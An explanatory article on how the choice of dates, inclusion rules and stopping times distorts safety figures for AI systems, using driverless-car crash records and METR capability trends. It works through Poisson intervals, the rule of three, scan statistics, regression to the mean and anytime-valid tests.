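# How the choice of evaluation window distorts claims about AI system safety

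## What an evaluation window is

An evaluation window is the stretch of operation that a safety figure covers. Companies, regulators and researchers describe the safety of AI systems with numbers such as crashes per million miles for driverless cars, or the share of attacks that get past a chatbot's safeguards. Each number depends on the dates it covers, the part of the system's use it includes, and the definition of a failure. Changing any of these can change the number even when the system stays the same. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from autonomous vehicles, because they have driven on public roads for years under reporting requirements, and outsiders can use the resulting records to redo the counts.

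An evaluation window has four parts: a start date, an end date, a rule for which operation counts, and a rule for which incidents count. The public safety record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, shows all four. It starts with the company's first rider-only mile (Waymo's term for driving with no human driver in the vehicle) and currently ends with June 2026. It counts 271.3 million rider-only miles and excludes test drives with a person at the wheel. The incident rule varies from one line of the record to the next. Over the same miles, the rate is 0.67 crashes per million miles when counting every crash in which anyone inside or outside the Waymo was allegedly injured, and 0.01 when counting only crashes with a serious injury or a death.

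Records that look quite different have the same four parts. A disengagement is a switch from autonomous to manual driving in a test vehicle because of a failure or a safety concern, and California has required companies with testing permits to file yearly disengagement reports. The latest reports cover 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025 and leave out driving under deployment permits, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that shift to other measures, such as system failures and hard braking.

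A fund track record lists an investment fund's returns over stated periods, and managers use it to attract new money. Like people who report accident counts, managers have a reason to start the record just after a bad year, so regulators prescribe some of the periods.

A red-team campaign is an organised period in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail, for instance by talking a chatbot into giving instructions it should withhold. The result is typically the attackers' success rate, or a statement that nobody succeeded within a given number of hours. It depends on which version of the model the attackers faced and how long they had.

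### Exposure, rate and benchmark

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts incidents, in miles, hours, attempts or conversations. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Without that division, a growing fleet looks increasingly dangerous. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives in crash reports to identify crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 of these in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles because mileage grew faster than crashes did.

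Often only the company knows the exposure. The US road-safety agency has collected crash reports on automated driving since 2021 under its Standing General Order, but it does not ask for mileage. Teoh and colleagues could compute crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its miles voluntarily. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the missing denominator as a central limitation of raw event counts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers, which requires no mileage but does not measure crash rates.

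A rate of 1.18 means little without a benchmark to compare it with. The benchmark is usually the rate for human drivers in the same city, and it has its own window. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in Phoenix had 4.21 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 and 5.55 in 2024. If a fleet's crash rate had been the same in both years, its rate relative to human drivers would still have fallen by about a quarter.

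Where the cars drive during the window also matters. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, describes a San Francisco deployment that began in areas where human drivers crashed less than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars drove more of their miles in dense districts, and the human crash rate for the same mix of areas rose to over 30% above the county average. Comparing the fleet before and after the launch therefore requires a different benchmark for each period.

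### How much a small count can tell

In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's yearly crash rates in Phoenix from 2021 to 2024 were 3.05, 0, 1.53 and 0.96 per million miles. The 2021 rate comes from a single crash in roughly 330,000 miles, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the fleet went from poor to perfect to middling.

The usual tool for telling chance from change is the Poisson model. It assumes that incidents happen independently of one another, at a constant underlying rate λ per unit of exposure. Over m units one then expects λm incidents, and the probability of exactly k is

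(λm)^k × e^(−λm) / k!

When three incidents are expected per window, about 5% of windows will have none and about 8% will have six or more, even if the system has not changed. The standard deviation of a count is the square root of its expected value, so the relative error is about 50% when four incidents are expected and 10% when a hundred are. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), which describes a method Waymo uses internally, relies on the same model and notes that the event classes of most practical importance tend to have fewer than five to ten events.

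Neither of the Poisson model's assumptions, a constant rate and independent incidents, holds exactly. Developers update software to change the rate, and in a red-team campaign one attacker's success may show the others which weaknesses to try. When incidents cluster like this, the counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts.

A 95% interval is a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate*, a paper on relapsing neurological diseases, gives the standard construction. For an observed count of k, the lower limit is the expected count at which k or more events would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the expected count at which k or fewer would. Dividing both by the exposure turns them into rates. If such intervals were built for many windows, at least 95% of them would contain the true rate,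 but this is not the probability that any particular interval does. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so it does not correct for a count that misses half the crashes.

For Phoenix in 2021, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 17 crashes per million miles. Human drivers there had 4.42 crashes per million miles that year, so the fleet's single crash is consistent with it being many times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. For 2024, with about 20 crashes in 20.9 million miles, the interval is 0.6 to 1.5, which is narrow enough for a useful comparison with human drivers.

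### When nothing has gone wrong

A window without incidents gives a rate of zero, which is almost never the true rate. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate after n units of exposure with no incident is about 3/n. The rule goes back to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explained it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a complication. If each operation carries a risk p, the chance of n operations in a row without a complication is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Even at n = 20, the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%. Eypasch then applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had a vascular injury that led to death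 or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

The bound is a worst case, and treating it as an estimate is misleading. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unseen effect look more common than it is.

Victor, Kusano and colleagues analysed one million early rider-only miles by driverless cars, with no reported injuries. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.95 per million miles, so those early miles alone could not show that the cars had a lower injury crash rate than human drivers there.

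Deaths are much rarer, so many more miles are needed. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same rate, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries. Waymo's total has since come close to 275 million miles, but the company still gives no separate figure for fatal crashes, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

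### One fleet, twelve months

An invented fleet drives 100,000 miles every month. Its monthly incident counts from January to December are 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 2. The table gives the incident rate for five windows from that year, with exact Poisson intervals.

| Window | Incidents | Miles | Rate per million miles | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full year | 18 | 1,200,000 | 15 | 8.9 to 23.7 |
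| First quarter | 10 | 300,000 | 33 | 16 to 61 |
| Last six months | 3 | 600,000 | 5 | 1.0 to 14.6 |
| Last month | 2 | 100,000 | 20 | 2.4 to 72 |
| Months 7 and 8 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 0 to 18.4 |

All five rates are correct. "No incidents in two months" sounds the best of them, but the rule of three puts the upper bound for those months at 3/200,000, or 15 per million, which is the full-year rate. A fleet that had been running at 15 all along would produce two such months about one time in twenty. (The table's 18.4 is higher because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top.)

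December's rate of 20 per million looks like a relapse, but two incidents are far too few to establish one. The drop from the first quarter to the last six months has stronger support because the two intervals do not overlap. If someone fixed the dates in advance, chance is a poor explanation, and something about the cars or their driving probably changed. In that case, the full-year figure of 15 does not describe the fleet in either spring or autumn, even though it is the most precise figure in the table relative to its size.

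### Recent or precise

Analysts who publish regular figures must decide what to do with old results. A cumulative record runs from a fixed start date to the newest data. For the invented fleet, the cumulative rate is 40 per million after January and falls to 15 by December, still three times the rate of the last six months, because the bad first quarter stays in the total. A rolling window has a fixed length and moves forward, so old results drop out as new ones enter. The rate over a three-month window falls from 33 in March to 3.3 in August, stays there through November, and doubles to 6.7 with December's two incidents. The same incidents raise the cumulative rate only from 14.5 to 15.

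An honest analyst could publish either. Someone who wants to know how a company's technology has affected road safety so far needs the whole record. A passenger deciding whether to get into the car tomorrow cares about the version now on the road, and last year's software is mostly irrelevant to that decision. Scanlon and colleagues note that, for records like their own company's, the all-time window allows the most statistical analysis but becomes less sensitive to improvements as miles accumulate.

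Waymo defends its cumulative record partly by pointing out that most of the miles are recent. Teoh and colleagues put its driverless driving from 2021 to 2024 at about 50 million miles, so more than four fifths of the 271.3 million miles date from 2025 or later. This growth keeps the record more current than that of the invented fleet, whose mileage stays flat. But the record still pools several hardware and software releases, so it could obscure a bad one.

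A separate window for each software version would be the best solution if each version drove enough miles. Suppose the invented fleet's rate settles at 5 incidents per million miles. At 100,000 miles a month, it would have one incident every two months on average, and collecting ten would take about 20 months. Even then, the interval around the measured rate would run from about half that rate to nearly double it. Few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long. Scanlon and colleagues also point out that there is no settled threshold for how large a change makes a new version.

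They discuss compromises such as cutting the record into blocks of equal mileage instead of equal time, so that each block has enough driving for a proper test, or keeping all the miles and giving the recent ones more weight. They recommend that companies publish several windows side by side. They also want researchers to fix the window before any analysis, because someone who has seen the monthly counts can pick dates that make the system look safer.

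## Choosing the dates after seeing the results

The one-in-twenty chance that the invented fleet would have no incidents in July and August applies only if someone chose those two months beforehand. At the same constant rate of 1.5 incidents a month, the chance that at least one pair of neighbouring months in the year has no incidents is 38%.

Suppose a system averages one incident a month for 24 months, with no change in its true rate. A three-month window chosen in advance has a probability of e^(−3), or about 5%, of containing no incidents. An analyst who chooses the window after seeing the results is more likely to find one without incidents, and the chance grows with the length of the record and the analyst's freedom to choose the dates.

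| Which three months may the analyst report? | Chance that at least one choice is clean |
| --- | --- |
| One quarter, named in advance | 5% |
| Any of the eight calendar quarters | 34% |
| Any three calendar months in a row | 55% |
| Any three-month stretch, starting on any day | 73% |

The last figure rises to 93% over four years instead of two. A company that must always report the most recent three months has only one window, so its chance returns to 5%, unless it also chooses when to publish.

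### Where the 73% comes from

Asmussen, Ivanovs and Nielsen (2015), in *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems*, study how long the longest gap between random events is likely to be. They have computer failures in mind, where a program that has to restart after every failure can finish only if there is a failure-free gap at least as long as its running time. They also count the time before the first event and the time after the last one as gaps, which is right for a safety record too.

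Let λ be the incident rate, T the length of the record and w the length of the clean stretch. The probability that the record contains no clean stretch of length w is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of

(−1)^k × e^(−kλw) × [ (λ(T − kw))^k / k! + (λ(T − kw))^(k−1) / (k−1)! ]

The k = 0 term is 1, and the sum includes only terms with kw ≤ T, because k clean stretches of length w can't fit in a shorter record.

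Every clean stretch begins either at the start of the record or just after an incident. With T = 24 and w = 3, it has to begin in the first 21 months to fit. At one incident a month, those months contain 21 incidents on average, so including the start of the record, there are on average 22 possible starting points. Three clean months follow each starting point with probability e^(−3), so the k = 1 term, which is the expected number of clean stretches, is 22 × 0.0498, or 1.095.

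An expected number above 1 can't be a probability. It is so high because records with two or more clean stretches count more than once, and the k = 2 term corrects for this by counting pairs. Two clean stretches take up six months, which are free of incidents with probability e^(−6) ≈ 0.00248. Removing those six months and closing the gaps leaves an 18-month record. It holds 18 incidents on average, which form an average of 18²/2 = 162 pairs of beginnings. Another 18 pairs consist of the start of the record and one incident. The total is 180 pairs, and 180 × 0.00248 ≈ 0.446.

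The signs alternate because records with three clean stretches now need a correction in the other direction, and so on. The factor e^(−kλw) is the chance that k windows are all clean. The first term in the brackets counts the sets of k beginnings that are all incidents, and the second counts the sets that include the start of the record. The sum is 1 − 1.095 + 0.446 − 0.083 + 0.007 − …, or 0.274, so the chance of at least one clean stretch is 0.726.

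Foxall and Soubrier (2025), in *Time of appearance of a large gap*, use an approximation for long stretches that in the present notation is λ(T − w) × e^(−λw). It gives a 4.5% chance of a clean six months in the two-year record, close to the exact 4.7%. It works only when a clean stretch is rare, so for three months it gives an impossible 105%. Foxall and Soubrier also point out that the problem is much simpler if someone specifies where the gap has to be. A safety claim with preset dates does specify this.

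### Why the rule of three fails here

If a system goes three months without an incident, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its incident rate at 3/3, or one incident a month. That bound is valid only if the analyst would have reported those three months whatever happened in them.

Suppose the true rate is 1.5 a month. A three-month window chosen in advance is then clean only 1% of the time, so the rule of three rarely misleads anyone. But there is a clean three-month stretch somewhere in the two years 32% of the time. An analyst who looks for one and applies the rule to it will report a false upper bound of one a month in almost a third of such records.

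The analyst can correct the bound for the choice of window. If the longest stretch without incidents in 24 months was three months, the corrected upper bound is the incident rate at which a stretch at least that long would have only a 5% chance of appearing anywhere in the record. That rate is 2.3 incidents a month, more than twice the bound from the rule of three. But there seems to be little reason to use this bound, because using the full record is easier and much more informative. If the full record has 24 incidents in 24 months, the ordinary 95% interval is 0.64 to 1.5 incidents a month.

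### Scan statistics

Searching the data for a bad period is sometimes legitimate. An analyst may want to know whether a fleet had an unusually bad period without knowing beforehand when it might have been. Statisticians use scan statistics for this. The mathematician Joseph Naus first published on them in the 1960s, and epidemiologists use them to judge whether a cluster of disease cases is more than chance.

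The analyst slides a window of fixed length along the whole record and notes the most extreme count. The analyst then compares it with the most extreme count the same search would find if the rate were constant, rather than with the count expected in a single window. Simple cases have formulas, such as the one above for clean stretches. In other cases, a computer can scatter the same number of incidents at random over the record and repeat the search, several thousand times. The p-value is the share of these random records that have a window at least as extreme as the one found in the real record. If exposure changed during the record, the window should cover a fixed number of miles or conversations instead of days.

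By this standard, a clean three months in the two-year record is unsurprising, because most such records contain one. The median length of the longest clean stretch is about three and a half months. The longest stretch would have to last almost six months to be as surprising as a clean three months whose dates were chosen in advance.

The same correction applies to critics who search for bad periods. In the 24-month record, a three-month window chosen in advance has an 8% chance of containing six or more incidents, but the chance that at least one three-month window contains that many is about 80%. A journalist could therefore usually find such a window and report that incidents had doubled, even if the system had not changed.

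The correction also weakens the pattern that looked clearest in the invented fleet's year. At a constant 1.5 incidents a month, the probability of ten or more in the first quarter is 1.7%. If the analyst looked for the worst three months wherever they fell, the probability of finding ten or more is about 19%. So the case for a real improvement after the spring depends a good deal on why the analyst compared those months.

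Analysts often vary the length of the window as well as its position. Martin Kulldorff extended scan statistics to this case in 1997, and the simulation still works if it repeats every search the analyst made. Researchers still disagree somewhat over how to balance short windows against long ones, because methods that do best for long spells can miss short ones. The bigger practical problem is that readers of a published figure usually can't tell how many other windows its author tried.

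### Bad years and what follows them

People can also search without noticing, when a bad result prompts them to act. Imagine 1,000 identical road junctions, each with four crashes a year on average. In any one year, about 51 will have eight or more crashes by chance, averaging 8.7 each. The road authority puts up warning signs at those 51. The next year they average four crashes, because that was their true rate, so the signs appear to have cut crashes by more than half.

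This is regression to the mean. Cases selected for their extreme results will on average show less extreme results when measured again. A report for the US Federal Highway Administration, on work done between 1987 and 1991, ranks it among the most serious problems in accident analysis and attributes it to authorities not choosing sites for treatment at random. Robinson, in *An Investigation into the Effect of Regression to the Mean*, examines sites in the north-east of England where the authorities introduced mobile speed cameras because casualties had been high in the period before. Any before-and-after comparison at those sites starts from a casualty count that was probably high partly by chance.

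The standard remedy is the empirical Bayes method. It estimates a site's underlying rate by combining the site's own count with the average for similar sites:

estimate = weight × group average + (1 − weight) × observed count

weight = φ / (φ + group average)

The number φ is larger when the sites in the group are more alike. A larger φ keeps the estimate closer to the group average and gives the site's own count less weight, because an unusual count among similar sites is probably chance. Analysts estimate φ and the group average from other sites, usually with a statistical model that predicts crashes from traffic and road type.

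*Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) has an example with a one-mile stretch of rural road. Similar roads average 4 crashes a year, this one had 12, and φ is 5. The weight on the group average is 5/9, and the estimate is 5/9 × 4 + 4/9 × 12, or about 7.6 crashes a year. Now suppose the authority rebuilds the road and next year it has 6 crashes. The simple comparison is 12 with 6, a fall of 50%. But without any rebuilding one would have expected 7.6, so the fall to credit to the rebuilding is about 21%. (With counts this small, even that could easily be chance.)

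The correction is often smaller. In *Data-Driven Safety Training*, from Missouri's transport department, the model predicts 7.27 crashes over three years for a stretch of highway that had 9. Combining the two numbers, with about 70% of the weight on the prediction, gives an estimate of 7.81.

A longer "before" period also helps, since a lucky or unlucky year counts for less in a longer average. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2012) examine whether a long enough period could make the empirical Bayes method unnecessary. Under the formula, if the rural road had averaged 12 crashes a year for five years, the weight on the group average would drop from 5/9 to 1/5, and the estimate would be 10.4. This removes most of the bias, but not all of it, and five years of old data are much less useful if the road has changed in the meantime.

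The main difficulty with AI systems is that they change. Developers update software after bad months, much as road authorities put up signs at bad junctions. The invented fleet had four incidents in January. If its true rate had been 1.5 a month all year, incidents would have fallen by more than 60% on average after a software update on 1 February, even if the update did nothing. But the fleet does not have five years of driving data on the same software, and there are few similar fleets to compare it with. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* uses data from more than 400,000 road segments in Ohio, whereas only a handful of companies run driverless taxis. An average across those companies would be unreliable, and so would any correction based on it. A much better test of an update would be to keep the old version on randomly chosen cars in the fleet.

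Good results also regress toward the mean. Someone who picks a system because it had a clean quarter should expect it to do worse in the next one. The 24-month system averages three incidents in the three months after its clean stretch, which can look like a sudden deterioration even though the system has not changed.

### Where a trend starts

The choice of dates can also change the slope of a trend. The best-documented case in AI is a trend in capability, measured by how long a task AI models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has the models attempt them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long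 the model can work on its own.

A model's time horizon enters safety arguments indirectly, since its length does not determine whether the model is safe. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, note that many leading developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their models need. If capability is doubling quickly, the safeguards have to be ready sooner.

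To find the doubling time, METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope depends on which models are included, and therefore on the start date. Poleg's *Old/New* gives METR's fitted doubling times for models up to April 2026 as about 188 days over all years and about 129 days since 2023. ryan_greenblatt's earlier blog post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), estimated the pace for single years.

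| Fit | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, via Poleg | All years to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8-fold |
| METR, via Poleg | 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days | 7.1-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 only | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |

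METR's two later fits end at the same point, so the start date alone raises the estimated growth from not quite fourfold a year to sevenfold. This difference is large compared with the effect of some other uncertainties in the data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Starting the fit in 2023 instead of at the beginning of the data shortens the doubling time by 31%.

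The faster pace since 2023 may be real, and needn't mean that someone picked that year to make progress look fast. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days for the fit since 2023, and 188 is well outside it. Kwa and colleagues suggested in March 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024. If it did, a single line through all the years is too shallow for the recent ones, and the shorter window is the better guide to the current pace. But the interval is calculated as if the start date were fixed in advance. If an analyst chose 2023 because the curve seemed to bend there, the interval is too narrow, for the same reason that the rule of three fails for a window picked because it was clean.

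The matter would also have been hard to settle earlier. The original paper covered models up to early 2025. When the researchers left out the shortest tasks, the growth rate from 2023 onwards was within 11% of the rate from 2019 onwards. The start date made a large difference only as newer models were added.

Part of the speed-up may come from the scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that starts just before models reached the 2-to-30-minute range overstates progress because it includes this easier jump.

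The choice of window also affects forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by year's end, while using the doubling time since 2023 would have given about 36. Cotra set her median at 24 hours, above the 2019 trend, because the recent pace might be faster. By early March she considered this forecast much too low, since a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours.

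That 12-hour figure has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. This is a problem for anyone fitting a trend, because the points at either end of a line influence its slope most, and the newest points here are the least certain.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article also gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but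 the original paper gave it as seven. Four months is roughly the later figure for the years since 2023.

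## Deciding when to stop counting and publish

Optional stopping means ending the count, or publishing, at a moment chosen because of the results so far. Someone can improve a safety figure by watching a growing record and publishing once it looks good, just as they can by picking a good window out of a finished record.

People let early results decide when they stop collecting data without meaning to deceive anyone. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) retells the case of a famous psychology study on the benefits of "power posing". The study's lead author later disowned the conclusion, partly because the team had checked the effect after roughly 25 subjects, then after another 10, another 7 and another 5. At the time, this had seemed like a way to save money. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted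 to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

### How the error grows with each look

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, provided the researcher runs it once on an amount of data fixed beforehand. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied what happens when researchers repeat the test as data arrive, including the chance of at least one significant result in the first 50 tests. For normally distributed data, *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* gives a false-positive rate of 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 32% after 50. With unlimited tests, a false finding is certain. McPherson's 1974 article puts the rate for ten tests at nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential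 analysis*.

Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Ten looks at the same growing dataset produce one less often, because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. The false positive rate also grows more slowly when the data are whole numbers. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a rate of 5.5% after ten looks at binomial data, such as wins and losses, and 10.7% after 20, because very few early results are extreme enough to count as significant.

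Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers and would average three incidents a quarter at their crash rate. At the end of each quarter, the company tests its total so far and announces that its cars are safer if a total that low has a probability of 5% or less at the human rate. It can do so after one quarter with no incidents, two quarters with at most one, three with at most three, four with at most six, or five with at most eight. Because incident counts are whole numbers, each test's error is below 5%, and the last test's is below 4%. But the chance that the company can make this false claim at least once in the five quarters is about 10%.

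### Milestones, clean runs and calendars

If a company decides in advance to publish at ten million miles, and does so whatever the count, it has run one test and its ordinary 95% interval is valid. Scanlon and colleagues cite one Waymo study that compares the company's cars with human drivers at 7.1 million miles and another that does so at 56.7 million. These figures look more like the mileage on the day someone closed the data file than like targets. That may be innocent, but a reader can't tell from the mileage alone whether anyone fixed the closing point beforehand.

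Publishing after a clean run is much worse, because a company that waits long enough will get one even if its system becomes no safer. If incidents happen at a constant rate λ, the average wait for a stretch of length w without one is (e^(λw) − 1)/λ. At one incident a month, the average wait for three clean months is 19 months.

Critics tend to do the opposite and publish just after a crash, because the crash prompts the article. A reporter who calculates a fleet's crash rate on the day of its fifth crash will overestimate it by 25% on average, because the window always ends with a crash. Excluding the fifth crash but keeping all the miles removes the bias.

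A fixed publication schedule, such as Waymo's quarterly updates, keeps anyone from choosing when to stop counting. However, if the company grounds its cars after a serious crash, that quarter's mileage depends on its incidents. Each release is also another check for a significant result, so a company that first finds a significant advantage over human drivers in its seventh release has had seven chances to find one.

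Scanlon and colleagues warn that as data accumulate, researchers can run more analyses, wait for some to become significant and present only those. They also point out that estimates will eventually converge on the truth if someone keeps redoing the analysis. This is a good reason to prefer a regular series of estimates to a single announcement, which nobody may ever update.

### Committing to a closing date

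The simplest remedy is to set the closing date or the mileage in advance and publish the result whatever it is. Carmakers have a formal version of this for testing before release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when no part of the car has malfunctioned.

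Their example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between collisions. They can add a safety factor. Before any test driving begins, they use a Poisson model to turn this benchmark into a required test distance and a pass mark. If the pass mark is zero false brakings, the rule of three gives a test distance of three times the acceptable average distance between false brakings.

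The commitment also has to cover late reports, for instance by setting a waiting period between the closing date and publication. Otherwise, the company can still choose how complete the count will be.

Companies often can't wait for a full review before estimating incident rates. Waymo wants estimates as soon as possible after the driving, when its reviewers have examined only some of the possible incidents. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* describes estimates that are unbiased at any stage of the review, even when only 10% of it is done. But if someone chooses which stage to report because the number looks good, the reported estimate is biased.

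### Dividing the error among planned looks

Medical researchers have an ethical reason to stop a trial early if one treatment is clearly better halfway through, because continuing means giving half of the new patients the worse one. Armitage (2013), in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, traces the methods for deciding when to stop to wartime factories. Inspectors would test a small sample from a batch of fuses, pass or fail the batch if the result was clear, and otherwise test more. Armitage brought the idea to medicine in the 1950s, when one investigator could check the results after every patient. Stuart Pocock worked out group-sequential tests for larger trials, which had committees that met periodically. These tests divide the permitted error among a planned number of looks at the data.

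The simplest correction divides the 5% equally, so each of ten looks gets a threshold of 0.5%. This is stricter than necessary because the looks share data. McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the total error at 5%, and he insisted that the trial's protocol should state the number and timing of the looks. Another common design, by O'Brien and Fleming, makes early stopping very hard. With five looks, the threshold is about one in 200,000 at the first and about 4% at the last, so a trial that runs to the end loses very little statistical power. Later versions allow the dates of the looks to change, as long as the results don't influence the timing.

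If the company with quarterly tests allowed a 1% chance of error at each of its five looks, it could claim an improvement after five quarters only if it had counted six incidents or fewer, instead of eight. It could not claim an improvement after the first quarter, even with zero incidents, because a system that had not improved would have a 5% chance of that result.

Armitage grew less interested in formal rules over the years. On the monitoring committees he served on in the 1980s, he did not try to apply a strict plan, largely because nobody could predict when the committees would look at the data. They also had to consider side effects and news from other trials. A deployed fleet has the same problem, and it has no natural last look because the cars keep driving.

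### Evidence that is valid at any stopping time

Newer methods need no schedule. Ramdas and colleagues explain them through betting. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets, at fair odds, against the hypothesis that a fleet is no safer than its benchmark. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a sceptic who turns one unit into 20 has strong evidence against it. The factor by which the money has grown is an e-value, and an e-process tracks it as data arrive.

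For incident counts, let a be the benchmark rate and b a lower rate that the company names in advance. After N incidents in exposure t, the sceptic's money is

M = (b/a)^N × e^((a − b)t)

M is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the record is at rate b than at rate a. Every mile driven raises M, and every incident lowers it by multiplying it by b/a. The company claims an improvement only when M reaches 20.

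If a = 4 and b = 2 incidents per million miles, each incident halves M. After 2.5 million miles with no incidents, M would be e^5, or about 148. With two incidents it is 37, and the company can claim an improvement. With three it is 18.6, just short of the required 20. The company may then keep counting, which would be cheating with an ordinary test, and another 38,000 miles without an incident will bring M to 20.

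With this rule, however, the company needs more miles. The table compares the rule with an ordinary one-sided 5% test with an end point fixed in advance.

| Incidents | Million miles needed, fixed closing point | Million miles needed, any stopping time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 4.24 | 4.96 |

A fleet whose true rate is 2 will need 4.9 million miles on average before M reaches 20.

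#### Why the error stays within 5%

Suppose the true rate is exactly a. In a very short stretch of exposure d, there is an incident with probability ad, which multiplies M by b/a. Otherwise M grows by the factor 1 + (a − b)d. Ignoring terms in d², the average factor is

ad × (b/a) + (1 − ad) × (1 + (a − b)d) = 1 + bd − ad + (a − b)d = 1

M starts at 1, so its average stays at 1. If the true rate is above a, incidents are more frequent and the average falls.

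Suppose the company stops as soon as M reaches 20, or at a distant deadline if it never does. Choosing when to stop a fair game doesn't change its average, so M still averages at most 1 at the stopping point. Because M is never negative, if it reaches 20 with probability P, those cases contribute at least 20P to the average. So 20P can't exceed 1, and P can't exceed 5%. A company with a different stopping rule can make the claim only if M has reached 20, so its chance of a false claim is no higher. The argument works for any deadline. The general result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939.

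#### From a test to an interval

A confidence sequence does the same for estimates. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for one moment fixed in advance.

A simple upper bound comes from running the test against every possible benchmark a, with b set to half of a, and keeping the rates that the test has not rejected. The bound is about (6 + 1.4N)/t. For a record with no incidents it is 6/t, which is twice the rule of three. The bound remains valid even if the company waits for a good moment to publish, as long as the count starts at the original start date and not after the last incident.

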